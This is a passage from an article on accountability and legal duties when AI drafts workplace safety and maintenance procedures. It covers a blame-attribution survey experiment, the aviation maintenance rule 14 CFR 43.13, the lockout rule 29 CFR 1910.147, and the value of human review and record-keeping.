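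TRADESAFE also ran a small experiment on blame. It showed respondents a safety procedure with a mistake and randomly varied how the procedure had been written. When the mistake led to a serious injury, 56% blamed company leadership or the safety department if AI had drafted the procedure without review, compared with 49% if a person had written it and 39% if someone had reviewed the AI's draft. With roughly 170 people in each group, the 7-point gap between unreviewed AI drafts and human-written procedures could be chance, but the 17-point gap between unreviewed and reviewed AI drafts is less likely to be.

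Only 18% of respondents said their workplace has a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. Herbert Post, a vice president of TRADESAFE, told Tilo that a named person should sign off on each lockout procedure. A signature helps only if that person compares the text with the current manual and the machine, because someone who reads only the AI's draft is unlikely to notice a wrong number that looks plausible.

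### What the law requires

The US aviation rule 14 CFR 43.13 requires technicians to use the manufacturer's current methods or accepted alternatives. If the manufacturer recommends special equipment, they must use it or an equivalent that the aviation authority accepts. Jo interprets the regulations as requiring technicians to read the certified manual itself, even if generated text has the same meaning. That is stricter than the wording of 43.13, which covers the methods technicians use but not where they read them.

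The US lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, applies when workers service a machine that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. Employers must develop, document and use procedures for controlling that energy, although some simple machines don't need a written one. The procedures must include specific steps for shutting down, isolating and securing the machine, placing and removing the locks, and testing that the locks work. At least once a year, an authorized employee other than the one using the procedure must inspect it. The employer must certify the inspection and record who carried it out.

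A correct answer from memory can therefore leave a legal duty unmet. Suppose a model correctly tells a worker to disconnect the K200's power supply, lock the switch and release the air from the tank. The worker may be safe that day, but the employer still lacks the written procedure that the rule may require for this machine. Nobody has inspected the instructions either, and the next worker may get a different answer.

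The aviation rule raises a different problem, because even if a torque value from memory is correct, the technician can't know that, or show it to an inspector, without opening the current manual. Retrieval makes this easier by identifying the document and revision, but the technician still has to confirm that the page is current and covers the aircraft.

Using AI doesn't transfer these duties to the software. WorkSafeNB, New Brunswick's workplace safety regulator, told employers that AI does not replace their duty of due diligence (Canadian HR Reporter, *WorkSafeNB warns employers*, 2026). In the United States, the law firm Morgan Lewis advises companies to write policies for AI in their safety programs, partly to create a record that people exercised informed judgement (*Using AI to Improve Safety*, 2026). A useful record for a maintenance answer would include the question, the pages and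 revisions retrieved, the answer and the person who approved it.

The lockout rule also requires an authorized employee to check the machine itself before work starts and verify that it is isolated and de-energized. If the instructions had left out the K200's air tank, the worker could tell from a gauge still reading 8 bar that the tank was pressurized, whether the omission came from a model, a manual or a colleague.
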